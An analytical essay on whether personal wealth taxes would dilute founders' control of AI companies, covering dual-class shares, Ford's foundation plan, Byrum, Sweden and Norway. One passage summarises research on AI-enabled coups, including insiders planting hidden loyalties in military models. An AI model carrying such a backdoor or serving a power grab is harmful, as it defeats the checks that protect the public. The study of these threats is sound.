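# Do personal wealth taxes reach the power that comes from controlling AI companies?

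## What a wealth tax measures and what control of a company consists of

A wealth tax is a tax on the value of everything a person owns, minus debts. A government may charge it once or every year. An income tax falls on what a person earns, and an estate tax on what a person leaves at death. *Progressive Wealth Taxation* (Saez and Zucman, 2020) reports that twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, levied a yearly wealth tax in 1990 and only four still did in 2017. In the United States, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders each proposed a wealth tax in 2019 while running for president.

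Supporters of wealth taxes want the revenue, but many also want to limit power. They think very large fortunes give their owners too much say over companies and politics. That worry applies to artificial intelligence in particular, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and a few people in each company decide what happens to those systems. Whether a tax on personal fortunes would change who those people are depends on what the tax measures and what control of a company consists of.

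### What the tax falls on

A tax office calculates a wealth tax by adding up the assets that count (the base), at the values the law puts on them, and applying a rate to whatever exceeds a threshold. Warren's proposal had a threshold of $50 million, a rate of 2% above that and 3% above $1 billion. A family with $2 billion would owe $49 million (2% of $950 million plus 3% of $1 billion), or 2.45% of its whole fortune. A family with $100 billion would owe $2.99 billion, or 2.99%. The threshold therefore makes little difference to the founders of the largest companies, who would pay close to the top rate on everything they own.

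Saez and Zucman's wealth tax base would include everything with a market price, such as shares, bonds, deposits, houses and stakes in private firms. They leave out human capital, such as a person's future wages, because nobody can sell it. This omission is sensible for a tax, but it means that a chief executive who owns few shares may run a huge company without the position adding anything to their taxable wealth. Nobody would pay the tax on a charity's right to appoint a company's board either, because a charity has no owners.

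The value of a company on a stock exchange is the number of its shares times the share price. Private companies are harder to value. Saez and Zucman would use the prices that investors pay in funding rounds and private share sales, and for smaller firms a formula like Switzerland's, based on the book value of assets and average profits. In a comment published alongside their paper, the economist Wojciech Kopczuk calls private valuations costly and notoriously speculative, and cites the office-rental company WeWork. A formula based on past profits would also give a very low figure for a young company that loses money, even when investors value it in the billions.

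Exemptions can stop a wealth tax from reaching the owners who control companies. The French and Spanish wealth taxes exempted business assets when the owner took a substantial part in running the business. Lawmakers meant to help people who were rich on paper and short of cash. But this kind of exemption removes the shares that carry control from the tax base and leaves in the shares of passive investors.

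### How votes attach to shares

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the charter, the company's founding legal document, sets how many votes each share has. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Control means the ability to decide who sits on the board and, through the board, what the company does.

Every share carries economic rights, which are claims on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale. Most also carry voting rights, which let shareholders elect directors and decide other shareholder matters. Charters usually keep the two in proportion by giving each share one vote, but Shill (2023) points out in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* that shareholders have no legal entitlement to this. A dual-class company issues super-voting shares, typically with ten votes each, to its founders and other insiders,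 and ordinary shares to the public. Some charters give the public's shares no votes. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, sold non-voting shares to the public, and by Shill's figures its two founders had 99% of the votes and about 9% of the equity.

Founders need outside money to grow but do not want to give up control in exchange, and investors who believe in a founder's plan may accept a dual-class structure that leaves the founder in control. Founder-controlled dual-class companies made up 3% of US stock market listings between 1994 and 2006 and 19% between 2017 and 2019. A decent argument for the arrangement is that it protects a long project from shareholders who want quick returns. An AI founder who wanted to delay a product for safety reasons could use the same protection.

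A little algebra shows how far votes and economic rights can come apart. Suppose a founder holds a fraction *s* of all shares, each with *m* votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. For every share in the company, the founder casts *ms* votes and the others cast 1 − *s*. The founder's share of the vote is therefore

*v* = *ms* / (*ms* + 1 − *s*).

The founder has a majority when *ms* exceeds 1 − *s*, which happens when *s* is above 1/(*m* + 1). With one vote per share, the threshold is a half. With ten votes per share, it is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. A founder with 20% of such a company casts 71% of the votes. If the stake is halved to 10%, the founder still casts 53%, which is enough to elect the same board.

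The threshold is higher if other people also hold super-voting shares. If they own a fraction *q* of the company in that form, it becomes (1 + (*m* − 1)*q*)/(*m* + 1). *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) puts the threshold for Facebook's founder in 2016 at 12.8%, and the formula gives the same figure if others held about 4.5% of the company in ten-vote shares. Nonvoting shares lower the threshold. According to the same paper, Snap's founders could sell until they had 2.8% of the company between them and still control it. Bebchuk and Kastiel define a lock on control as having more than half of the votes or commanding a majority of the board. They examined the governance documents of dual-class companies and found that over 80% of the companies would let the controller keep the lock with less than a tenth of the equity.

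People can dominate a company without a guaranteed majority of the votes, particularly when nobody else owns much of it. Shill cites Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who argued in 1932 that the shareholders of large companies were too scattered and too poorly informed to oversee the managers. So breaking up a founder's holding does not by itself give the public a say, and it may strengthen the managers or the investment funds that buy the shares.

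### What the controllers of an AI company decide

In most industries, a company's board makes decisions about products, prices and investment. The leaders of an AI company do too, but some of their decisions affect people well beyond their customers. They decide whether to release a new model and who may use it, which can mean everyone, a list of approved firms, one government or only their own staff. They decide what the model will help with and how much testing it must pass. They also accept or refuse contracts with armies and intelligence agencies, and negotiate the conditions.

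*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, explains why such choices could decide who governs. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, and their ability to refuse is an effective check. If AI systems can do their work, a small group no longer needs their cooperation. The leaders of a company or a government could build systems that obey them personally. An insider could train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep sole access to AI abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking. An AI developer's leaders are well placed to attempt any of these, and also to prevent them.

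It is uncertain how long a lead in such abilities would last. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that rival developers will probably match the model's offensive abilities and that openly available models will eventually do so too, which would end the leading company's monopoly. The post argues that this spread would still be dangerous, because a smaller coalition could then cause targeted political disruption. If so, changing who controls a single company would address only part of the problem, and a smaller part as the abilities spread.

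Controlling a company also brings a more familiar kind of political influence. Shill connects dual-class shares with US Supreme Court rulings that widened companies' constitutional rights, including their freedom to spend on politics. A founder who controls the votes can direct the company's political spending as well as their own. If the founder owns 9% of the equity, they bear nine cents of each dollar the company spends, and the other shareholders bear the rest. Controlling shareholders have certain legal duties to the other shareholders, and governments can regulate, but these limits restrict how controllers behave without removing them from control.

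### The dispute over dispersal

Saez and Zucman argue that a yearly wealth tax would reduce the control that founders and heirs hold over their companies. In their model, a billionaire who pays 1% of a fortune each year gives up 1% of the stake. If Bill Gates held 10% of Microsoft before the first payment, he would hold 9.9% after it, and his share would keep shrinking with each later payment. They also recalculated the fortunes on the Forbes lists of the richest Americans since 1982 as if Elizabeth Warren's proposed wealth tax had applied throughout. Gates would have had $36.4 billion in 2018 instead of $97 billion. Mark Zuckerberg, whose fortune was much newer, would have had $44.2 billion instead of $61 billion.

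They infer that share ownership would disperse sooner and that founders might lose control of their companies faster. This does not worry them much. They write that American companies have long coped with the separation of ownership from control, and that the evidence suggests outside chief executives do better than family heirs. But the difference between Gates and Zuckerberg makes the argument harder to apply to AI, because the tax reduces old fortunes most and the fortunes that AI companies have created are new.

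A further difficulty is that a person can run a company without the shares that a wealth tax would take away. In their model, Saez and Zucman assume a rate low enough that Gates remains chief executive and chair and makes the same decisions as before. They also recall that Steve Jobs returned to run Apple with no Apple stock. Both points help their case that the tax would not deprive companies of able founders, but they also illustrate this difficulty.

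Lusiani and DiVito (2022) make the political argument more explicitly in *Billionaire market power*, an essay on the site of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns for tax reform. Both worked at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank. They estimate that the ten richest Americans held over 60% of their wealth in shares of companies they controlled, and the richest fifty over 75%. Such people might have to sell stock to pay a wealth tax. Lusiani and DiVito call these sales "a feature not a bug" because they would reduce one person's say over matters such as mergers and executive pay. They concede that a company with many small owners still gains from market power, and they also want stronger antitrust enforcement. The Roosevelt Institute's *Concentrated Markets, Concentrated Wealth* (2024) similarly argues that dominant firms draw wealth from consumers and communities and pass it to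 shareholders and senior executives.

Kopczuk objects that net worth is the wrong target. For most of the harms that worry supporters of the tax, he writes, wealth is "just a proxy", and a government can address the harm directly, with antitrust law for monopoly, reform of the political system for political power, and an estate tax for dynasties. He counts the loss of founder control as a drawback. Under a "radical" rate of 10% above $1 billion, applied since 1982, Jeff Bezos's stake in Amazon would have been 2.4% in 2018 instead of 16%, probably with a large effect on his ability to direct the company. Supporters agree that the tax would reduce founders' control in this way, but they welcome it. The disagreement is harder to settle for founders with super-voting shares, whose power does not shrink in proportion to their stakes.

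The sides also disagree about whether a wealth tax would weaken a founder's motive to seek monopoly profits. Lusiani and DiVito think it would, because the founder would keep less of the resulting rise in the share price. Kopczuk replies that a wealth tax takes only 2% of an extraordinary gain, while a tax on capital income would take 20% or more. That comparison somewhat understates the wealth tax, which is charged every year. After ten years at 2%, it has taken about 18% of the original gain, whereas a capital gains tax due only on sale has taken nothing from an owner who never sells. Kopczuk would rather tax gains as they arise, so that owner would be taxed too. In any case, weakening the founder's motive would not change who controls the company.

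### Four ways a tax could reach power

A wealth tax could affect an owner's control of a company or political influence in four ways. The owner might have to sell voting shares to pay the tax, or might pay it in shares. The tax base might count the votes attached to the owner's shares. The tax could also leave the owner with less money to spend on politics.

Forced sales are the easiest to analyse. Suppose the founder pays a yearly rate *t* entirely by giving up super-voting shares, and the charter turns those into ordinary shares when they change hands. After one year the founder's fraction is *s*(1 − *t*), and after *n* years it is *s*(1 − *t*)^*n*. The share price drops out of the calculation. If it doubles, the bill doubles, but each share sold also pays twice as much of it. Setting the remaining stake equal to the threshold 1/(*m* + 1) gives the time until the founder loses the majority:

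*n* = ln((*m* + 1)*s*) / −ln(1 − *t*).

A company can slow or stop this decline with a buyback, in which it buys its own shares and cancels them. If it cancels a fraction *b* of all shares each year and the founder sells none to it, the founder's fraction grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*). Combined with the tax, the yearly factor is (1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*), so the founder's stake stays the same when *b* equals *t* and rises when *b* is larger. The table shows how many yearly payments it takes to bring a founder below half of the votes.

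| Yearly rate | 60% of shares, one vote each | 20% of shares, ten votes each | 20% of shares, ten votes each, buybacks of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 79 | never |
| 2% | 10 | 40 | 78 |
| 3% | 6 | 26 | 39 |
| 5% | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 8% | 3 | 10 | 11 |

So a 2% or 3% tax would disperse a founder's control within a decade if the founder has ordinary shares and a modest majority. With super-voting shares, this would take a generation or more, unless the rate were as high as 8%, the top rate Sanders proposed. In the meantime, the tax could worsen the founder's incentives. A controller with a small stake bears little of the cost of bad decisions and still cannot be voted out, and Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the resulting distortions grow steeply as the stake falls. By that reasoning, a tax that cut a founder's stake from 20% to 10% would leave the founder in control with less to lose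 from bad decisions.

Some founders would lose votes more slowly than the formula implies, and others would lose them faster. A founder who covers half the bill from dividends, loans or other investments sells shares half as fast, and one who owns nonvoting shares can sell those first without losing votes. But a founder who sells shares for cash may also owe tax on the gain. If capital gains are taxed at 20% and the shares cost the founder almost nothing, paying a 2% wealth tax means selling 2.5% of the stake. New share issues also dilute founders. If a company adds a fraction *g* to its voting shares each year, the yearly factor becomes (1 − *t*)/(1 + *g*), and in a fast-growing company that pays its staff in stock, *g* may matter more than *t*.

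A legislature could instead base the tax on voting power, as California's Proposition 40 attempted to do, and treat a founder with 53% of the votes as the owner of 53% of the company. For a founder whose shares carry ten votes each and make up 10% of the company, this would multiply the taxable holding by about 5.3, so a 2% tax would take 10.5% of the shares' value. Saez and Zucman would similarly tax a charitable foundation's assets as the founder's own for as long as the founder controls them. The economist Gregory Mankiw, commenting on their paper, objected that Bill and Melinda Gates would then have a large incentive to reorganise their foundation's management. Such a reorganisation would reduce tax revenue, but it might help disperse power if the new managers were really independent.

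A wealth tax could be paid in shares, with the owner giving the state stock instead of cash, an idea that French politicians have debated with the AI company Mistral in mind. This answers the complaint that founders are rich on paper and cannot pay. Saez and Zucman note in a 2021 brief for T20 Italy, a forum of think tanks attached to the G20, that shares, unlike houses, are easy to divide. In their earlier paper, they suggested payment in stock for large private companies whose owners dispute the valuation. The government would then sell the shares, which would create a market price. The effect on control depends on what happens to the shares' voting rights under the company's charter when they are transferred, and on what the state does with the shares. If it sells them to scattered investors, the result resembles a forced sale. If it keeps the shares and votes them, the state gains a say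 in the company, and Kopczuk finds the implications daunting. Saez and Zucman also suggest that charities could give 2% of their board seats to representatives of the public instead of making a 2% payment, which would tax control directly.

A wealth tax might reduce the political influence of the rich by limiting their contributions, without changing who controls any company. Saez and Zucman cite an estimate that 0.01% of the US population supplies over a quarter of political contributions, and Zucman, in a comment for the *Guardian*, writes that unchecked wealth has corrupted American democracy. The economist Jason Furman, speaking in the discussion of Saez and Zucman's paper, doubted that a wealth tax would help. He said that a candidate at a fundraiser with the seven wealthiest Democrats in New York would sit with the same seven people after the tax, though the seats might cost less. He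 added that the tax could even increase political giving, because money given away this year would not be taxed next year. George Akerlof, another economist at the meeting, disagreed and linked concentrated wealth to the underfunding of regulators and the tax service.

The Cato Institute's *Wealth Taxes* predicts that a wealth tax would increase cronyism. Europe's experience gives this some support, since lobbying there helped win exemptions that greatly weakened the taxes. None of this affects the company's own political budget, which counts toward a founder's taxable wealth only through the share price.

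The same questions therefore apply to every AI company. The first is who makes the decisions, which could be a founder with votes, a chief executive whom the board trusts, a group of trustees, a charity or a supplier of computing power. The second is what that position is worth on paper, and how much of that value a tax office would count in anyone's net worth. The third is whether someone else would be making the decisions after the owners had paid the tax.

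## Ford, Sweden and Norway: how owners kept control under earlier taxes on fortunes

In the 1930s the Ford family of Detroit faced a 70% estate tax. Twenty years later the family still held every vote in the Ford Motor Company. The case is relevant to wealth taxes because the estate tax threatened to make the Fords sell enough shares to lose control, an outcome many supporters of a wealth tax hope for. Sweden and Norway are closer comparisons because they taxed wealth every year, but researchers have measured less about who kept control there.

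### The 1935 tax and the Ford plan

Congress raised the top rate of the US estate tax from 20% in 1931 to 45% in 1932, 60% in 1934 and 70% in 1935, as Jacobson, Raub and Johnson show in *The Estate Tax*. The 70% rate applied above $50 million. In 1941 Congress raised the top rate to 77% and applied it above $10 million. These rates were far higher than those of any yearly wealth tax. A tax of 2% a year would take 70% of a holding only after sixty payments.

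People at the time expected the tax to break up the company's ownership. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan predicted in 1935 that Ford would be "driven into diversified ownership" through enormous sales of stock, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political and charitable groups. Henry Ford feared this too. He and many others thought Congress had aimed the tax at his company, according to EBSCO's *Ford Foundation Is Established*.

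As *Control Stock* (Abrahamson, 2020) describes, Ford's lawyer proposed dividing the company's stock into a large nonvoting class, Class A, and a small voting class, Class B. Henry and his son Edsel would leave their nonvoting shares to a new charitable foundation and their voting shares to the family. An estate owed no tax on what it left to charity, so the family would owe tax only on the voting shares. Edsel chartered the Ford Foundation in January 1936 with a gift of $25,000, and the large transfers came later through the two men's wills.

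Time's *The Ford Family Sells*, from 1955, reported that the foundation held 3,089,908 nonvoting shares. The family held all 172,645 voting shares and 190,347 nonvoting ones, and 108 executives held 42,140 nonvoting shares. The foundation therefore had 88.4% of all the stock, or 89.5% excluding the executives' shares, while the family had 10.4% of the stock and all the votes. Writers often say that the foundation received 95% of the company, but that figure is the nonvoting class's share of all the stock.

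### Two deaths

Edsel Ford died in 1943, at 49. Time's *Death & Taxes* put his holding at 41.65% of a company worth $718 million and estimated the estate tax at $225 million, using a rough rate of 75%. But only a twentieth of the company's stock was voting shares. If the tax office valued them at the same price per share as the rest, Edsel's were worth about $15 million, and the tax on them would have been about $11 million at the same rate.

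Henry Ford held 55% of the stock when he died in 1947. He left 94,955 voting shares to his four grandchildren and their mother, and 1,804,140 nonvoting shares to the foundation. The voting shares were 5% of his holding. Time's *No Model Change* reported that the taxes might reach $66 million and that most people in the car industry thought the company had the cash. At the 1943 valuation, the tax on his voting shares would have been about $15 million. The higher forecast must have included tax on other property or used a higher price for shares that carried control. The family kept all its votes, as it had after the earlier death.

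Without the plan, the family could well have lost its majority. If the Fords had kept a single class of voting shares and sold stock to pay both tax bills, at Time's 1943 valuation and tax rate, their holding would have fallen from 100% to 69% after Edsel's death and to about 28% after Henry's. The bills would have totaled about $520 million. The company had $231 million in cash and other liquid assets at the end of 1941, so it could not have covered both.

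Abrahamson cites an estimate that the plan saved the heirs $321 million in tax. The estimate probably comes from taking 77% of $417 million, the value the foundation gave its Ford stock for tax purposes. But "saved" is misleading, because the family gave up almost nine-tenths of the company to avoid a tax of about three-quarters. Paying the tax would have left them richer. Time wrote in 1943 that the family would consider the loss of hundreds of millions a fair trade for control.

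The motive is still in dispute. A 2024 Fortune history of the family and the foundation calls the record nuanced and stresses Edsel's charitable purpose. Cutlip, a historian of public relations, cites a history of one of the foundation's offshoots that treats the 1935 law as an influential factor. The timing supports the tax explanation, and so does Henry Ford's opinion of philanthropy. According to Abrahamson, he thought charity encouraged dependence and foundations were slow and conservative. Even if the Fords gave the stock away to do good, that would not explain why they first removed its votes.

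The plan used a foundation to reduce the tax bill and nonvoting shares to protect control. Even without the foundation, the heirs could in principle have kept the share split, paid the full tax by selling nonvoting stock to the public and still elected the whole board. But they would have needed buyers for shares without votes, and finding them later became a problem for the family.

### How the family gave up sole control

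In 1948 Henry Ford II, Edsel's eldest son and head of the car company, signed away the family's control of the foundation, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy. He and his brother Benson kept two votes on a board of sixteen. This did not weaken their control of the car company, because the foundation's shares in it carried no votes.

But the foundation depended on one company's dividends, which were uncertain from year to year, so in 1954 it decided to sell part of its stock. According to Financial History (2017), the magazine of the Museum of American Finance, both the trustees and the New York Stock Exchange believed that buyers would want voting rights. The trustees' finance committee met almost twenty times that year to settle the terms, including what the family should receive for giving up its exclusive vote.

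Under the agreement, each old nonvoting share became 15 new shares and each old voting share became 21. The family's new Class B stock would carry 40% of the votes, whatever its share of the company, and the other voting stock would carry 60%. The six extra shares for each old voting share, about 1.04 million in all, raised the family's stake from 10.4% to 12.1%. They were worth roughly $67 million at the $64.50 a share that the public paid in January 1956, which valued the whole company at about $3.4 billion. The family therefore cut its votes from 100% to 40% in return for about 2% of the company's value, and it kept what Time called working control.

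| Date | Family's share of the stock | Family's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the foundation | 100% | 100% |
| 1955 | 10.4% | 100% |
| 1956, under the agreement | 12.1% | 40% |
| April 2026, Class B only | 1.8% | about 40% |

The last row comes from two sources. Ford (2026) reported 70.9 million Class B shares and 3.91 billion ordinary ones in April. According to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Ford Motor Company*, a shareholder proposal on a site run by the investor network PRI, each Class B share has 36 votes. Together, these figures give Class B shares 39.5% of the total votes.

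The agreement fixed the votes of the whole class, not of each share, so the earlier formula for a founder's votes does not apply. The charter lowers the class's 40% of the votes only if the class becomes small enough. At Ford, the votes per share rise as the family's class shrinks, so relatives who sell shares to pay a tax pass power to those who keep theirs. The fixed total is also why the family has lost most of its economic stake over seventy years of dilution but hardly any of its votes.

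With 40 percent of the votes, the Ford family can be outvoted only if nearly all the other shareholders agree, which they rarely do. Ford's *Notice of 2026 Virtual Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists William Clay Ford Jr. as executive chair and two more members of the family as nominees to a board of fifteen. The chief executive, Jim Farley, is not a member of the family. The board recommended that shareholders vote against the proposal to give every share one vote.

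The Ford family lost sole control when the foundation wanted to sell its shares and the stock exchange wanted those shares to carry votes, at least eight years after the deaths that triggered the tax. The tax contributed indirectly by giving the family a reason to create a large shareholder with its own interests. If the foundation had stayed loyal to the family, it might never have asked for votes.

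### Byrum and the taxation of kept votes

Unlike the Fords, who gave away non-voting shares, Milliken Byrum gave away voting shares in three small Ohio companies he controlled. In 1958 he put the shares into a trust for his children, with a bank as trustee, but kept the right to vote the unlisted shares, veto their sale and replace the bank with another corporate trustee. When he died in 1964, he owned 59%, 35% and 42% of the three companies but, with the trust's shares, controlled 71%, 83% and 88% of the votes.

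The tax office said that the trust's shares belonged in Byrum's taxable estate. The law taxed property that a person had given away but continued to enjoy until death, or whose income the person could still direct. The government argued that Byrum's votes let him do both, because he could choose directors who would keep paying him a salary and, through them, decide when the trust received dividends.

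The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this, six to three, in *United States v. Byrum* (1972). Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that "enjoyment" meant a substantial present economic benefit, and that votes alone were not one. He noted that a controlling shareholder had legal duties to the other owners, and that a small company might have no profits to distribute. He added that many people had written trusts relying on the older rule, and that Congress was better placed than a court to change it.

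Justice Byron White thought the majority was wrong "in all substantial respects". He pointed out that buyers regularly pay a premium for control of a company, so control must have value. Byrum had also used his votes to keep salaried positions. White noted that the trust held shares worth $89,000 and received $339 in dividends from them in its first five years, less than 0.1% a year. After Byrum died, the companies raised the dividend from 10 cents a share to $2. The majority replied that nobody had shown whether the companies could have paid more before, and that insurance on Byrum's life might explain the increase. Even so, White's point about the premium is hard to answer, because the majority treated control as worthless although investors pay for it.

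Congress sided with White, changing the law in 1976 and rewriting the change in 1978 as section 2036(b) of the tax code. According to an IRS *National Office Technical Advice Memorandum* (1999), Congress thought votes were so significant a part of a share that a donor who keeps them should count as still enjoying the share. The rule applies to a "controlled corporation", which the U.S. Code (2011) defines as one in which the donor, after the gift and within three years of death, owned or could vote stock with at least 20% of the voting power. The 20% includes votes that the donor casts as a trustee, as a partner or through an understanding with someone else.

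Greenleaf Trust's *The IRC 2036b Trap* (2026) gives the example of a father who puts company stock in a trust and names himself to vote it for ten years. If he dies in that time, his estate must include the full value of the stock, with no discount. He cannot avoid this by giving up the votes on his deathbed, because the law also counts rights he gives up within three years of death.

Section 2036(b) therefore taxes people who give away shares but keep the right to vote them as if they still owned those shares. This raises their tax but does not take away their votes while they live. The rule also does not cover the Ford method. FindLaw's *IRS Monkey Wrench for Closely Held Corporation Voting Stock* (1999) describes the usual way around the rule. An owner first divides the company into 1% voting and 99% nonvoting stock, which is tax-free, and then gives away the nonvoting stock. The rule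 does not apply because the shares given away never carried votes. According to FindLaw, appraisers often value such gifts at a 40% discount because the recipients get no say in the company.

Suppose an owner does this with a company worth $1 billion. Giving away the nonvoting shares may incur gift tax. The owner would keep all of the votes and, if each voting share is worth the same as a nonvoting one, $10 million of stock. That is below the threshold of Warren's proposed wealth tax, so the stock alone would not trigger the yearly tax. The children or their trusts might owe tax on the other $990 million, but they could pay it by selling nonvoting shares, which would leave the owner in control.

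The rule also leaves some room for owners who do not use corporations. The law firm Katten notes that Byrum concerned corporations and that its reasoning still influences cases about family partnerships. In its 1999 memorandum, the tax office tried to narrow this gap by applying section 2036(b) to a man who had moved company stock into a family partnership and voted it as a general partner.

### The limit on foundations

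After the Fords, hundreds of business owners used foundations in a similar way. Many gave a foundation enough voting stock to control the company and filled its board with relatives and friends. A commission on philanthropy estimated that such "control stock" made up 40% of everything donors had ever given to foundations. Abrahamson shows that some of these gifts produced little charity at first. The Ford Foundation gave away about $1 million a year until Henry Ford's death, and as late as 1968 the Houston Endowment paid out only 14.4% of its income.

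Congress had discussed the problem since 1943. An earlier committee report, quoted in Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, proposed denying any tax deduction to a donor who controlled both the foundation and the company whose stock it received. In 1969 Congress instead limited how much of a company a foundation could own, in what is now section 4943 of the tax code. Under the general rule, set out in IRS *Private Letter Ruling 1311035* (2013), a private foundation may own up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus the percentage that "disqualified persons" own. Disqualified persons are mainly the foundation's large donors, its managers, their close relatives and the businesses they control. If they own 15% of the voting stock, the foundation may own 5%.

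The foundation may also hold nonvoting stock, but only if the disqualified persons together own no more than 20% of the voting stock. The Ford family held 100% of the votes in 1955 and 40% after 1956, so the 1969 rule would have barred the Ford Foundation from keeping its nonvoting shares permanently in either case.

The limit rises to 35% when outsiders have effective control of the company, and a foundation that receives shares as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess. In 2018 Congress allowed a foundation to own all of a company's voting stock if the company gives its profits to charity and the donor's family does not run it. A foundation that breaks the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it still fails to sell. The rule applies to private foundations but not public charities, which matters for OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

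The limit forced sales. Congress gave existing foundations up to 35 years, but Abrahamson reports that several of the largest, including Kresge and Lilly, sold quickly. The limit's effect on control is less clear. By 1969 an owner could often control a listed company with 20% of the shares or less, and Congress later let business owners' estates pay their tax in instalments, which from 1981 could run for up to 15 years. Both made owners less dependent on a foundation to keep control. But the limit restricts what a charity may hold, which a tax on personal wealth cannot do.

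### Sweden: a wealth tax that exempted the main owners

Sweden taxed wealth from 1911 until it abolished the tax in 2007. *Swedish Wealth Taxation (1911–2007)*, by the economists Gunnar Du Rietz and Magnus Henrekson, traces the tax's history. The top rate reached 4% in 1983 and was 1.5% in the tax's last years. Throughout this time a few families, most prominently the Wallenbergs, had dominant influence over the country's largest companies.

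The Wallenbergs' control runs mainly through foundations. The banker Knut Wallenberg and his wife Alice, who had no children of their own, set up the largest in 1917. The foundations are the main owners of Investor AB, a listed company with large stakes in Swedish industrial firms, and hold about 23.3% of its capital and 50.2% of its votes. Investor's A shares are super-voting shares, with one vote each, while its B shares have a tenth of a vote.

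A shares make up 40.6% of Investor's capital. If the foundations' whole stake is in A shares, other people's A shares make up about 17.3% of the capital. The threshold formula from the previous section then puts the stake needed for a majority of votes at 23.2% of the capital, just below what the foundations have. They could sell almost nothing without losing their absolute majority, although a holder with 49% of the voting power would still win nearly every vote.

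Investor's stakes extend the foundations' control to other companies. Investor holds about 17% of the capital and 22% of the votes in Atlas Copco, which makes industrial machinery. The foundations' indirect economic share of Atlas Copco is 23.3% of 17%, or about 4%, but their voting majority in Investor lets them direct 22% of the votes.

A personal wealth tax could not reach shares owned by foundations, and Swedish law exempted charitable foundations from its wealth tax. Sweden also had no equivalent of the American limit on foundations' business holdings. Members of the Wallenberg family nevertheless hold the important positions. Jacob Wallenberg became chair of Investor in 2005, and Peter Wallenberg Jr. became chair of the largest foundation in 2015. A tax on everything either man owned would have covered only a small fraction of what they helped to control.

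Parliament changed the tax for owners who held their shares personally. In the early 1990s it exempted business assets in unlisted companies. Shares on the stock exchange's main list remained taxable, while those on its smaller lists were exempt, so an owner could escape the tax by moving the company's listing. In 1997 parliament removed this incentive by exempting owners with at least 25% of the votes in a company on the main list. Small shareholders in the same companies still had to pay. The exemption worked against any aim of using the tax to disperse control, because an owner with 30% of the votes who sold down to 20% would have lost it.

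The tax does not seem to have created this pattern of ownership. Investor dates from 1916, when new banking rules led the Wallenbergs' bank to move its shareholdings into a separate company, and the largest foundation dates from 1917. The wealth tax was low then, and Swedish companies used shares with unequal votes long before its rates peaked. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007, but the Wallenberg foundations still have their majority in Investor. If tax had been the main reason for the arrangement, some of it should have disappeared by now.

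Tax probably did strengthen the pattern. Henrekson and the economist Ulf Jakobsson have argued that Swedish policy favoured foundations and other institutions over individuals as owners of companies. An individual paid tax on wealth, dividends and inheritance, while a charitable foundation avoided most of these taxes and could hold shares indefinitely. Over several generations, that would make a large difference to who could afford to keep a controlling stake. Some founders left the country instead, among them Ingvar Kamprad of IKEA. The evidence suggests that tax made one existing way of keeping control more attractive than the alternatives, but did not disperse control.

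### Norway: dividends instead of sales

Norway still has its wealth tax, and its records let researchers link individual owners to their companies. The top rate has been 1.1% since 2022. The law counts shares at 80% of their value, so an owner pays at most 0.88% of a shareholding's value each year. For unlisted companies, the law uses the value of the assets in the tax accounts and leaves out goodwill, which favours the owners of fast-growing companies.

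A rate this low would disperse control slowly even if owners sold shares to pay the tax. By the earlier formula, a founder with 60% of a company's ordinary shares would fall below half after 21 yearly payments. But an owner who controls the board can have the company pay a dividend instead. Norway taxes dividends at about 38%, so the owner needs a dividend of 1.42% of the shares' value to cover a wealth tax of 0.88%, before any allowances. The dividend goes to all shareholders in proportion to their shares and doesn't change anyone's votes.

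In *Shareholder Illiquidity and Firm Behavior*, Janis Berzins, Øyvind Bøhren and Bogdan Stacescu studied private Norwegian firms with a controlling shareholder. They used an increase in the wealth tax on the owners' homes because it was unrelated to how the firms were doing. After the increase, firms whose owners were short of cash paid higher dividends and grew more slowly. The tax affected these firms without the owners selling their controlling stakes.

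In *An Imperfect Wealth Tax and Employment in Closely Held Firms*, Marie Bjørneby, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed reached a more favourable result for the tax. They compared employment in firms after tax reforms that changed some owners' bills more than others'. They found no sign that the tax reduced employment, and some evidence that it increased it. One explanation is that Norway counts money in a bank account in full, but its valuation of a company may barely include money the owner spends on training staff or building up the business.

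The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the tax holds firms back. They measured dividends, growth and jobs, but not how many owners lost a majority or a board seat. Their results make it plausible, but do not establish, that most owners paid without selling control. The studies also cover mostly small, established firms. A young AI company that pays no dividends and raises billions from investors could not use the Norwegian method.

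Norwegian owners can also move abroad. The industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke moved to Switzerland in 2022 and kept about two-thirds of Aker, an investment company listed in Oslo. Norway's wealth tax does not apply to former residents' shares, so Røkke could avoid the tax and still elect Aker's board.

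## Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX: founders with super-voting shares

Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Elon Musk use super-voting shares to control three companies that build large AI models. Zuckerberg founded Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Page and Brin founded Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has owned his AI company, xAI, since February 2026. Super-voting shares carry ten votes each at all three companies, but the founders' stakes and the companies' charters differ widely. As a result, the same wealth tax could end one founder's majority in a few years but take more than a century to end another's.

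### Stakes and votes

| Founder | Company | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Larry Page | Alphabet | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet | 5.9% | 25.3% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | about 42% | 82.3% |

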